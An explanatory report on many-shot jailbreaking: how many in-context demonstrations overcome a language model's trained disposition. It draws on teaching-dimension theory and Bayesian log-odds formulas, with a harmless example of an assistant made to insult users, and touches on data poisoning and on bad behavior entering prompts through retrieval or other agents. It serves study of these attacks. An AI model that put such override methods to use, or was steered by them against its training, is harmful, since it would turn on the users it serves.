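# How many demonstrations it takes to teach a language model an unwanted behavior in context

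## Demonstrations in a prompt and the behavior they can change

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its prompt, all the text it receives before it replies. In-context learning is a change in behavior that comes from the prompt, without any change to the weights. For instance, if a prompt includes two or three tables in the same layout, the model will often use that layout for the next table.

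Enough examples in a prompt can sometimes also bring back behavior that developers trained a model to avoid, such as insulting people or explaining how to commit crimes. When an attacker does this on purpose, with dozens or hundreds of examples, it is called many-shot jailbreaking. Working out how many examples are enough takes both mathematics and experiments.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained an assistant to be courteous. Somebody then fills its prompt with dialogues in which a user asks an ordinary question, such as what the boiling point of water is, and the assistant answers correctly but also calls the user stupid. The prompt ends with a new ordinary question. The assistant would almost certainly answer this question politely if there were no such dialogues before it, but might not if there were a thousand.

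### Probabilities, nats and log-odds

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a reply, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, 2023). The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so any finite score yields a probability above zero. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, a reply of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.009.

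Such products shrink fast, so researchers work with logarithms. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a reply is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Each additional nat divides the probability by e, about 2.72. The four-token reply has an NLL of 4.7 nats. A lower NLL means a more likely reply. Because each token adds to the NLL, long replies tend to have high NLLs. A fair test of the effect of demonstrations therefore has to compare replies of similar length or, better, the same reply each time.

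The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (nats) | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
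| 99 in 100 | 99 to 1 | +4.6 | 0.01 |

The last two columns usually measure different things, even though their values for rare events are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. NLL describes one exact reply, while the log-odds that matter here describe a whole kind of behavior. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, each with its own weight. Each component is a mode, so the courteous assistant has a courteous mode and an insulting mode.

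Suppose the insulting mode has a probability of one in a million, and one specific insult makes up a thousandth of that mode's output. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that insult is 13.8 nats for the mode plus 6.9 for the choice of insult, or 20.7 nats. Demonstrations that make the insulting mode nearly certain remove the 13.8 nats but may leave the 6.9 unchanged, because the mode can still produce many other insults. So a falling NLL curve doesn't by itself show where the insulting mode became the more likely one.

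The ill-behaved component's weight may be even smaller than one in a million. For Llama models from 2023, Wolf and colleagues estimated the natural logarithm of one over that weight at 18 to 30, which puts the weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. These estimates are rough because they rely on separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the real components, which nobody can extract from a model.

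A model can also give some probability to a behavior that never appears in its sampled replies. Many systems use truncation sampling, which keeps only the likelier tokens at each step, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales what remains. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes common variants, including top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set that covers a chosen share of the probability. An insult that opens with a one-in-a-million token will never be sampled this way. An experimenter who only counts insults in sampled replies could therefore record none after one, three or five demonstrations, even while the log-odds of an insult were rising.

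### Demonstrations and in-context learning

A demonstration, or shot, is an example exchange in the prompt, made up of a request and a reply. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) represents a demonstration as a pair (x, y) of input and output, and the model draws its answer to a new input from a distribution conditioned on K such pairs. The terms "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. GPT-3's context window, the maximum amount of text it could process at once, typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the model scored 81.5 with no demonstration, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so the first demonstration raised the score more than all the others combined. Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations became practical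 only with later models, which have much longer context windows.

Some authors define in-context learning more broadly. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term for any adaptation of a model to its context, which would include adapting to plain instructions. The broad definition also fits this report, though the context discussed here is nearly always demonstrations.

A prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its stored weights, and an algebraic identity partly explains how. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that running such a block with context gives the same output as running it without context but with slightly modified feed-forward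 weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result and confirmed it on multi-layer transformers that predict linear functions, but left models trained on language for future work.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, give a reason to doubt that demonstrations are just temporary fine-tuning. Across 18 models, they split the change in a model's internal states into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, the constant part alone preserved about 85% of the gain. With demonstrations, the constant part preserved less of the gain and pointed in a direction nearly at right angles to LoRA's. So even if the resulting behavior is similar, demonstrations change the model's internal states in a different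 way that depends more on the input.

A more abstract account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In the version in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026), the model starts with a prior probability for each task it might be facing. Each demonstration multiplies a task's probability by the likelihood of that demonstration under the task, and the reply averages over the tasks, weighted by the results. If the only candidates are a courteous mode and an insulting mode, each rude dialogue multiplies the odds of the insulting one. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so log-odds are the natural scale for this problem. The evidence per demonstration is how much one demonstration raises the log-odds of the unwanted mode.

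It is less settled whether real models work this way. Fan notes that the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter for an ideal Bayesian learner but can matter in actual transformers. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to the curves of real models and found that it did about as well as non-Bayesian formulas. They conclude only that the behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

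A user can write demonstrations into a prompt, but they can also accumulate unintentionally during a conversation. A model retains nothing between calls, so, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, anything that should carry over has to go into the next prompt. A chat system therefore resends the earlier turns with each new message. If the model gives a rude reply in the third turn, that reply is part of the prompt in the fourth and has exactly the form of a demonstration. Polite replies also act as demonstrations and, in the analysis of Wolf and colleagues, strengthen the well-behaved component, so a user needs more text to elicit the unwanted behavior through a conversation than through a single prompt.

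Demonstrations can also enter a prompt through retrieval. Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt, so a customer-service archive full of hostile transcripts could supply dozens of insulting exchanges at once. When several AI agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt, so unwanted behavior could spread by imitation.

### How training makes a behavior improbable

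A trained disposition is a tendency, such as refusing or staying polite, that training has put into the weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. That text contains many insults, so the pretrained model can produce them. Two further training methods then make insults less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on selected examples, here courteous replies, and adjusts the weights to lower their negative log-likelihood (NLL). Because probabilities sum to one, making courteous replies more likely makes other replies less likely overall, but the plain form of the method never penalizes insults directly.

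Reinforcement learning does. The model generates replies, a reward function scores them (often a second model that has learned from human comparisons), and the weights shift toward replies with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive what this combination aims at:

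new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose all insults earn one reward and all courteous replies a higher one. The log-odds of an insult then fall by the difference between the rewards divided by β. If the original model gave an insult once in a hundred replies (log-odds −4.6) and the difference is 9.2 times β, the log-odds fall to −13.8, or one in a million. A larger difference lowers the probability further, but it never reaches zero, because the factor exp(reward / β) is positive for any finite reward.

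Korbak and colleagues explain that reducing the probability of unwanted text to zero would take a hard rule, such as multiplying the probability of every text that contains a curse word by zero. A developer can impose such a rule with a filter that discards bad outputs, such as insults, but the filter has to recognize them. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty would also reduce the probability to zero in theory, since its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, but the resulting model keeps repeating itself.

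The formula describes an ideal that practical algorithms only approximate. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show one reason in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for producing one exact sentence. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it produced the sentence too rarely to be rewarded. The same problem should limit suppression. Once insults are down to one in a million, training hardly ever generates one to penalize, so it does little to reduce them further.

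Researchers disagree about how much later training adds to the skills a model gained in pretraining. *Neural Thickets* (2026) supports the view that later training mostly selects among those existing skills, but Clay and colleagues found that rewards for partial progress can teach a model to do things it almost never did before. The dispute matters little for the courteous assistant, since nobody doubts that a pretrained model can be rude.

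Prompts can bring back behavior that training has suppressed. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the prior of unsafe behavior, but enough demonstrations still brought it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites similar results for other kinds of prompt, in models that had learned broad misbehavior from narrow harmful training data. Further fine-tuning on benign data reduced the misbehavior in standard tests, but certain cues in the prompt could still bring it out. Prompts can also encourage wanted behavior. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt written to elicit helpful, honest and harmless replies made models of that time less toxic.

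### What "how few" can mean

The question is how few demonstrations of insults will make the courteous assistant insulting. "Few" can refer to the number of demonstrations, their total length in tokens, or the evidence they provide, measured in nats, and these measures can rank the same prompts differently.

The one-in-a-million assistant is 13.8 nats away from even odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a short rude dialogue takes 40 tokens and carries 2 nats of evidence, while a long one takes 300 tokens and carries 5. Reaching even odds would then take seven short dialogues (280 tokens) or three long ones (900 tokens). The evidence required is the same in both cases, but using long dialogues takes fewer demonstrations and more tokens.

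Papers also count demonstrations in different units. Wolf and colleagues count sentences. Arora and colleagues count examples but multiply the count by a fitted coefficient, because examples differ in how informative they are and a model processes them token by token. In their tests on small models trained on artificial data, longer examples generally had a higher coefficient.

Override happens when the demonstrated behavior becomes more probable than the trained disposition. If rude and polite are the only options, this happens when the probability of the insulting mode passes one half. The number of demonstrations at which its log-odds cross zero is the transition point. (With a third option, such as an empty reply, override can come a little earlier.) Other targets take more or fewer demonstrations. Getting insults 99% of the time requires log-odds of +4.6, which takes ten of the short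 dialogues instead of the seven needed for override. Four are enough to get insults one time in a thousand. If a company's assistant held a million conversations a day, all with four such dialogues in the prompt, it would insult about a thousand users daily.

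## The smallest set of examples that teaches a concept

The seven short dialogues that brought the courteous assistant to even odds all carried the same evidence, as if someone had picked them at random. Someone who chooses examples carefully can often use fewer. Since about 1990, computer scientists have worked out how few examples are needed to teach learners much simpler than a language model, and for many of those learners they can prove the exact minimum.

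### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

In this theory, an instance is something that can be labelled, such as a number, an email or a request to an assistant. A concept is a rule that labels every instance positive or negative. "Insult the user if the request is about chemistry, and otherwise don't" is a concept because it divides all requests into two groups. A concept class is the set of concepts that the learner considers possible. A labelled example is an instance with the label that the true concept gives it.

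A consistent learner never contradicts the examples it has seen. Kuykendall (2017), in *Teaching Dimension*, defines this for a learner that predicts labels one at a time. Each prediction must agree with some concept in the class that fits all the earlier labels. If several concepts fit, the learner may follow any of them.

A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other in the class. Any consistent learner that sees the whole set has only one concept left to follow. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which appeared in a journal in 1995, used such sets to define the teaching dimension of a class C:

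TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the number of examples needed to teach the concept that requires the most, assuming the teacher picks the best possible examples for each concept. A single concept that needs many examples can therefore give the whole class a high teaching dimension.

The definition came from earlier work by Goldman, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. In their model, a teacher picks the instances, the learner guesses each label before seeing it, and the researchers count the wrong guesses. With the best teacher, the worst-case count equals the teaching dimension, because a consistent learner can keep guessing wrong until only one concept fits the labels it has seen. Shinohara and Miyano developed the same framework independently.

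Goldman and Kearns required a teaching set to work for every consistent learner to rule out prearranged codes. If the teacher and the learner could number the concepts and the instances in advance, the teacher could convey concept 57 by showing instance 57, whatever its label. One example would then be enough to teach any concept, which would make the teaching dimension meaningless.

Even without codes, a few examples can single out one concept among billions. Suppose an assistant insults users only when a request is both in English and about chemistry. The learner knows that the rule is some combination of conditions on 20 yes-or-no features of the request. For each feature, the rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which makes 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. Four examples are enough:

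- Two English chemistry requests that both get insults but differ in all 18 other features. They show that none of the 18 matters.
- A chemistry request in another language and an English request about another subject, each otherwise identical to one of the first two, that both get polite replies. They show that the rule needs both conditions.

With r relevant features out of n, the same method takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if every feature is relevant. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* takes this result from Goldman and Kearns.

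Other classes are far harder to teach. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the teaching dimension grows exponentially for the class of formulas that combine yes-or-no features using only "and" and "or", even if the formulas are fairly short. Even the best teacher therefore can't teach all of them with few examples. However, the teaching dimension never exceeds the number of concepts minus one. Every wrong concept differs from the right one on at least one instance, so one example per wrong concept is always enough.

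Finding the smallest teaching set can also be hard. Each example rules out some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the minimum set cover problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

### Finding a threshold on a line

Suppose a filter gives each email a score between 0 and 1 and marks it as spam if the score reaches some threshold. The learner knows how the filter works but not the threshold. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold like this to compare three ways of getting examples.

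In passive learning, the examples come at random. The threshold must lie between the highest score with a negative label and the lowest score with a positive one. If n scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, neighboring scores are about 1/n apart, so the learner's error is also about 1/n. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

In active learning, the learner chooses a score and asks for its label. The best strategy is to always ask about the middle of the remaining range, so that each answer halves it. The error after n questions is about 1/2^n, so the learner needs about log₂(1/ε) questions to reach an error of ε.

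A teacher who knows the threshold can teach it with two examples. If the threshold is 0.3, the teacher can show a negative example at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005. Every threshold that fits both examples lies in the 0.001 gap between them, and the teacher can reduce the error further by moving them closer together.

| Error allowed | Random examples | Questions by an active learner | Examples from a teacher |
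|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | about 10,000 | about 13 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | about 20 | 2 |

The teacher does so well because one example can rule out many thresholds. The negative example at 0.2995 rules out every threshold at or below that score. But the two examples don't identify the threshold exactly, because infinitely many thresholds fit in any gap between examples. No finite teaching set can therefore identify a threshold exactly on a continuous line. If scores come only in steps of 0.01, two neighboring scores with different labels identify the threshold, so the teaching dimension is 2.

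### One insult or none

In the next case, examples are much less informative. Take n possible requests and n + 1 concepts. Under each of the first n concepts, the assistant insults the user on a different one of the requests and is polite on all the others. Under the last, it is always polite. If we represent each concept as the set of requests that get an insult, the concepts are the n single-element sets and the empty set.

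Teaching one of the single-insult concepts takes one example, the request that gets the insult, because no other concept in the class fits it. Teaching "always polite" takes n examples, one for each request, because a polite reply to a request rules out only the concept in which that request gets the insult. The teaching dimension is therefore n, the highest possible for a class of n + 1 concepts.

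When a class has the highest possible teaching dimension, a single concept makes it that hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns proved that removing that concept lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

The same class looks easy by a different measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of instances if its concepts produce every possible combination of labels on that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. To be approximately right, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error.

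The VC dimension of the insult class is 1. Any single request can get an insult or a polite reply, depending on the concept, but no concept has insults on two requests, so the class shatters no pair. The thresholds also have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels a lower score positive and a higher one negative. Two classes can therefore have the same VC dimension even when one takes two examples to teach and the other takes a thousand.

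The low value still makes sense for approximate learning. If a learner sees a few polite replies and assumes the assistant is always polite, it is wrong on at most one request in n. Teaching "always polite" takes many examples only because the learner has to get every request right.

The VC dimension can also be larger than the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns built a class in which each concept has its own instance, which is positive only for that concept, and the labels on a few shared instances encode the concept's number in binary. With 1,024 concepts, the ten shared instances take every combination of labels, so the VC dimension is 10. The teaching dimension is 1, because a positive label on a concept's own instance identifies it.

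### Learners with an order of preference

Most people who saw an assistant answer 50 of 1,000 requests politely would conclude that it is always polite, because they assume so until something contradicts it. In several newer models of teaching, the learner has a similar order of preference among hypotheses, and the teacher knows that order.

Recursive teaching, which Sandra Zilles and colleagues introduced in 2011, orders the concepts in a class step by step. It finds the concepts with the smallest teaching sets and removes them from the class. It then repeats this with the remaining concepts, which now have fewer alternatives to rule out, until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set that any step requires. *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* describes it as the worst-case number of labelled examples needed to learn any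 concept in this model.

In the insult class, the procedure first removes the n single-insult concepts, each of which takes one example to teach. That leaves only "always polite", which takes no examples because no other concepts remain. The most examples needed at any step is 1, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1 instead of n. This works only if the learner favors concepts that the procedure removes later. It chooses "always polite" if it sees no insult, and switches to the concept that contains the insult if it sees one.

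In preference-based teaching, the learner ranks the concepts and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. A teaching set then only has to rule out the other concepts that the learner doesn't rank below the target. For finite classes, the best possible ranking requires the same number of examples as recursive teaching, but preference-based teaching also works for some infinite classes where the recursive procedure cannot proceed.

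The threshold is such a case. If the learner prefers higher thresholds, a single positive example at 0.3 teaches the threshold of 0.3 exactly, because it eliminates every threshold above 0.3 and the learner picks the highest one left. The recursive procedure can remove the threshold at 0 in its first step, but it can't continue because there is no next-lowest number on a continuous line.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the ranking. If the learner ranked "always polite" last, the teacher would again need all n examples to teach it. But no ranking makes teaching harder than in the original model, because a full teaching set leaves only one concept to rank.

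Early upper bounds on the recursive teaching dimension of a class with VC dimension d also depended on the number of concepts. *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* removed that dependence with a bound of d × 2^(d+1), which is 4 for d = 1 but 20,480 for d = 10. Hu, Wu, Li and Wang later proved that the recursive teaching dimension grows at most in proportion to d². It can exceed d, so the best possible bound would be linear, meaning some constant times d. Whether a linear bound holds appears to be still open in late 2026, since Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cited the quadratic bound in November in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*.

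Cai and colleagues study a related problem, in which someone keeps a few examples from an existing dataset and later reconstructs all of its labels from them. For example, suppose the positive points all lie inside some upright rectangle and the negative points outside it. Keeping at most four positive points, one for each side, is enough to draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive points. A teacher who can invent points needs only two, at opposite corners, if the learner always picks the smallest rectangle. For a general class of VC dimension d, the best earlier method kept a number of examples that grew exponentially with d. Cai and colleagues reduced this to roughly d² (times a logarithmic factor), plus a little extra information. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously.

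A third approach, non-clashing teaching, needs the fewest examples of any model that forbids codes and has the teacher present the whole set at once. It requires only that, for any two concepts, at least one example in their teaching sets distinguishes them. In March, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) presented a proof that the number of examples needed never exceeds the VC dimension. But in October, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still described that question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, so it's unclear whether specialists accept the proof. Khazaliya and Kuske settled the question for one family of classes, based on networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples always suffice for these classes, but deciding whether one is enough is computationally hard.

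### Teaching as an optimization problem

The models so far assume little about how the learner works. If the teacher knows the exact learning algorithm, the task becomes an optimization problem, which Zhu and colleagues write in this general form:

minimize: teaching risk(model) + η × teaching cost(data)

subject to: model = the learner's output on the data

The teaching risk measures how far the resulting model is from the one the teacher wants. The teaching cost can be the number of examples or anything else the teacher wants to save, and η sets how much the cost matters. The teacher can also fix the acceptable risk and minimize the cost, or cap the cost and minimize the risk. The original teaching dimension is a special case in which the cost is the number of examples, the learner outputs the set of all concepts that still fit the examples, and the risk is zero if this set contains only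 the target and infinite otherwise.

A teacher who knows the learner's algorithm can need far fewer examples. A support vector machine separates two groups of points by placing a flat boundary as far as possible from both. With one point in each group, it places the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A teacher can so convey any boundary with two points, even in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where the VC dimension of such boundaries is 1,001. A learner that accepts any boundary consistent with the examples would learn very little from the same two points.

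The learner's algorithm can also make correct examples insufficient. Zhu and colleagues show this with ridge regression, which in their example fits a line through the origin and penalizes steep slopes. Suppose the true slope is 2, the penalty has weight 1, and the teacher shows the correct point (1, 2). The learner minimizes (slope − 2)² + slope² and gets a slope of 1. A teacher who knows the penalty can instead show the incorrect point (1, 4), which leads the learner to the true slope of 2.

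An honest teacher could repeat the correct point. After n copies the learner's slope is 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.8 after nine copies and 1.98 after 99, but never reaches 2. This learner starts with a bias toward zero, and repeated evidence gradually overcomes it. Learners with probabilistic priors behave similarly, and they are a much better model of an assistant with a trained disposition than the consistent learner is.

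Nothing in the optimization problem requires the teacher to be friendly. In a training-set attack, also called data poisoning, somebody tampers with the data from which a system learns. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold to the emails it receives. An attacker who knows how it adjusts can send emails that move the threshold until certain spam gets through. The attacker solves the following problem:

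minimize: distance(model, attacker's target) + η × size of the change to the data

subject to: model = the learner's output on the changed data

The attacker faces the same problem as the teacher, but has a different target and keeps the change small to avoid detection rather than to save the learner's time. A theorem about the minimum number of examples therefore holds whether the purpose is good or bad, as long as the learner, the target and the permitted examples are the same. Teaching the courteous assistant to be rude through its prompt is also a problem of this kind, with demonstrations as the data and no change to the weights.

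### Counting the length of the examples

A small number of examples can contain a lot of information. Jan Arne Telle, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri proposed a measure called teaching size, which counts the total length of the examples instead of their number. In the optimization problem, teaching size is another teaching cost.

Two examples are enough to teach the threshold to within any error ε, but the teacher has to write their scores more precisely as ε shrinks. Distinguishing scores that are 0.001 apart takes about 10 binary digits per score, and distinguishing scores a millionth apart takes about 20, so the two examples together take about 20 or 40 digits, plus their labels. The teaching size therefore grows with log₂(1/ε), like the number of questions an active learner asks, even though the number of examples stays at two.

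In the insult class with 1,024 requests, naming a request takes ten binary digits. The teaching size is therefore about ten digits for a single-insult concept and about 10,000 digits for "always polite" in the original model.

The length of each demonstration matters as well as the number of demonstrations. A single demonstration could be a long conversation with 20 insults. Counting it as one shot would make the assistant look very easy to override, although the model has processed as much rude text as it would in 20 separate dialogues with one insult each.

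### Where language models break the assumptions

Every minimum above depends on knowing something about the learner. The original teaching dimension doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm, but it requires a list of the concepts the learner considers, which nobody has for a language model. The optimization approach requires knowing the algorithm, including its settings. If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but not the weight of the penalty, no finite set of examples is guaranteed to teach the exact slope. Zhu and colleagues note, however, that the teacher could estimate the penalty by asking the learner for predictions along the way.

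Finding the smallest teaching set is even harder for a large neural network. Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, explain that the usual optimization works poorly if the teacher can't see the learner's parameters or if there are too many of them to compare with a target. Their method ignores the parameters and repeatedly halves the dataset while trying to preserve its distribution. This yields useful examples but doesn't prove that no smaller set would work. Selected demonstrations for language models can likewise do better than random ones without being the best possible.

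The theory also sets a stricter goal than override. A consistent learner has to identify one concept exactly, with the right label on every instance, while the courteous assistant only has to become more likely to insult than to be polite, with any insult. A looser goal can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For the threshold, two examples were enough for an approximate answer, but an exact one was impossible. The comparison with language models is complicated, however, because a mode is a probability distribution over replies rather than a rule with one correct label per request, and two modes can overlap.

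This overlap undermines the most important assumption, that a single contradiction eliminates a concept. In the insult class, a learner that strongly prefers "always polite" drops it after one insult, because the concept doesn't allow any. Its preference only decides between concepts that fit the examples equally well. A language model's trained disposition toward courtesy can persist after an insult, because a courteous mode still gives rude text a small probability, for example when the assistant quotes somebody.

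In the classical theory, an example provides either no evidence against a concept or an infinite amount, measured in log-odds, whereas a demonstration provides a finite amount. A rude dialogue worth 2 nats is only about 7.4 times as likely under the insulting mode as under the courteous one, so the assistant with a one-in-a-million prior on the insulting mode needs seven such dialogues, instead of one, before that mode becomes the more likely of the two.

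## How many examples it takes to overcome a prior

A Bayesian learner, unlike a consistent learner, can keep favoring a hypothesis after many examples that fit it badly. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, worked out how to teach such learners. For an assistant with one wanted and one unwanted mode, the same approach gives a short formula for the number of demonstrations needed.

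### Teaching a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner's posterior probabilities are its priors, multiplied by the probability of the examples under each hypothesis (the likelihood) and rescaled to sum to one. The teacher knows the priors and the likelihoods, and looks for the examples that minimize this sum:

−log(posterior probability of the target) + cost of the examples

The first part is zero if the learner gives the target a probability of one, and 0.69 if it gives the target a probability of one half. It grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

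The classical teaching dimension is a special case of this problem too. Zhu gives every concept in a finite class the same prior. Under each concept, the labels it predicts have probability 1 and the opposite labels have probability 0. One contradicting example then reduces a concept's posterior probability to zero, and the remaining concepts stay equally probable. If the penalty per example is small enough, the best choice is a smallest set of examples that rules out every concept except the target.

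In another of Zhu's examples, the learner has to decide which of two bell curves produced some numbers, and no number can completely rule out either curve. The curves have the same width and are centered at −0.25 and +0.25, and the learner considers them equally likely at first. With the chosen width, a number x provides −x nats of evidence for the left-hand curve, so seeing −2 raises that curve's log-odds by 2.

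More extreme numbers teach faster, so the example restricts the teacher to numbers between −d and d. To teach the left-hand curve, the best teacher shows −d every time. If each example costs c, the best number of copies, before rounding, is:

n = (1/d) × log(d/c − 1)

With d = 2 and c = 0.01, n is about 2.6, so the teacher should show three copies. If c is at least half of d, no example helps enough to justify c, and the teacher should show none.

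A Bayesian learner usually assumes that its examples are independent random draws. Three copies of the same extreme number clearly aren't, but the learner in this theory updates as if they were.

### The formula for two modes

Suppose the courteous assistant has a prior p for its insulting mode and 1 − p for its courteous mode, and its prompt contains k demonstrations that are independent of one another within each mode. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each mode is proportional to its prior times the product of the k demonstrations' probabilities under that mode.

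Dividing one by the other gives the odds, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-odds after k demonstrations = log(p / (1 − p)) + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ

Each D measures the evidence from one demonstration. It is the log of the ratio of the demonstration's probability under the insulting mode to its probability under the courteous mode. A polite reply is more likely under the courteous mode, so its D is negative and lowers the log-odds of the insulting mode.

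Now suppose every demonstration carries the same evidence D, and call it a failure if the assistant is still in its courteous mode after the demonstrations. For the probability of failure to be at most e, the log-odds have to reach log((1 − e)/e). Solving for k gives:

k = [log((1 − p)/p) + log((1 − e)/e)] / D

The result must be rounded up to a whole number. The first logarithm is the evidence needed to reach even odds, and the second is the additional evidence needed to reach the required reliability. If e is one half, the second logarithm is zero and k is the transition point.

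For a prior of one in a million, a tolerated failure e of 0.05 and 2 nats per demonstration, k is (13.8 + 2.9)/2, which rounds up to 9 demonstrations, two more than even odds require. The table gives k for other values, all with e = 0.05.

| Prior of the unwanted mode | D = 5 nats | D = 2 nats | D = 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 9 | 168 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 7 | 16 | 306 |

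The prior has a surprisingly small effect on the number of demonstrations needed. Making the insulting mode a million times less likely, from one in a million to one in a trillion, raises the evidence required by only 13.8 nats, or seven more demonstrations at 2 nats each. The evidence per demonstration matters much more. If it falls from 2 nats to 0.1, overcoming a one-in-a-million prior takes about 20 times as many demonstrations. To double the number of demonstrations needed (k), a developer can either halve the evidence per demonstration (D) or roughly square the prior.

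Zhu's formula for the bell curves is the same one with p = 1/2, D = d and e = c/d. The penalty per example, c, therefore determines how much failure the best teacher accepts, which is 0.005 when d = 2 and c = 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also describe a version of the teaching problem in which the teacher fixes the acceptable risk, which here means choosing e first and then finding the smallest k.

### A lower bound

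Real demonstrations don't all carry the same evidence. Let D_max be the most evidence that any single demonstration can carry. Since k demonstrations can't add more than k × D_max to the log-odds, no selection of demonstrations can succeed unless:

k ≥ [log((1 − p)/p) + log((1 − e)/e)] / D_max

This bound is the counterpart of a teaching dimension, because it limits even the best teacher. If some demonstration provides D_max of evidence, and provides as much each time it is repeated, as with the bell curves, the teacher can achieve the bound, rounded up to a whole number.

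Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, define a teaching dimension for learners with priors. Their learner returns the concept with the highest posterior probability (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, concept). Its teaching dimension is the smallest number of observations that lets a teacher make it return whichever concept in the class the teacher chooses. In the two-mode case, the courteous mode takes no observations to teach, since the learner returns it by default. If the teacher can repeat the best demonstration, the insulting mode takes k demonstrations, where k is the smallest whole number for which k × D_max exceeds log((1 − p)/p). With a prior p of one in a million and a D_max of 2 nats, the teaching dimension is 7.

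Simon and Telle also prove upper bounds for classes of ordinary yes-or-no concepts, including one based on the VC dimension. Those bounds apply only to a learner whose priors and likelihoods make teaching as easy as possible. A learner with a strong enough bias against the target can need arbitrarily many examples.

Using the lower bound for a language model requires knowing D_max, but there are far too many possible demonstrations to check. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of tasks and assumes that every task gives every token a probability above some fixed constant, whatever text comes before it. This assumption would limit D_max. Each token could carry at most log(1/constant) nats of evidence for the unwanted mode, because its probability under that mode can't exceed 1.

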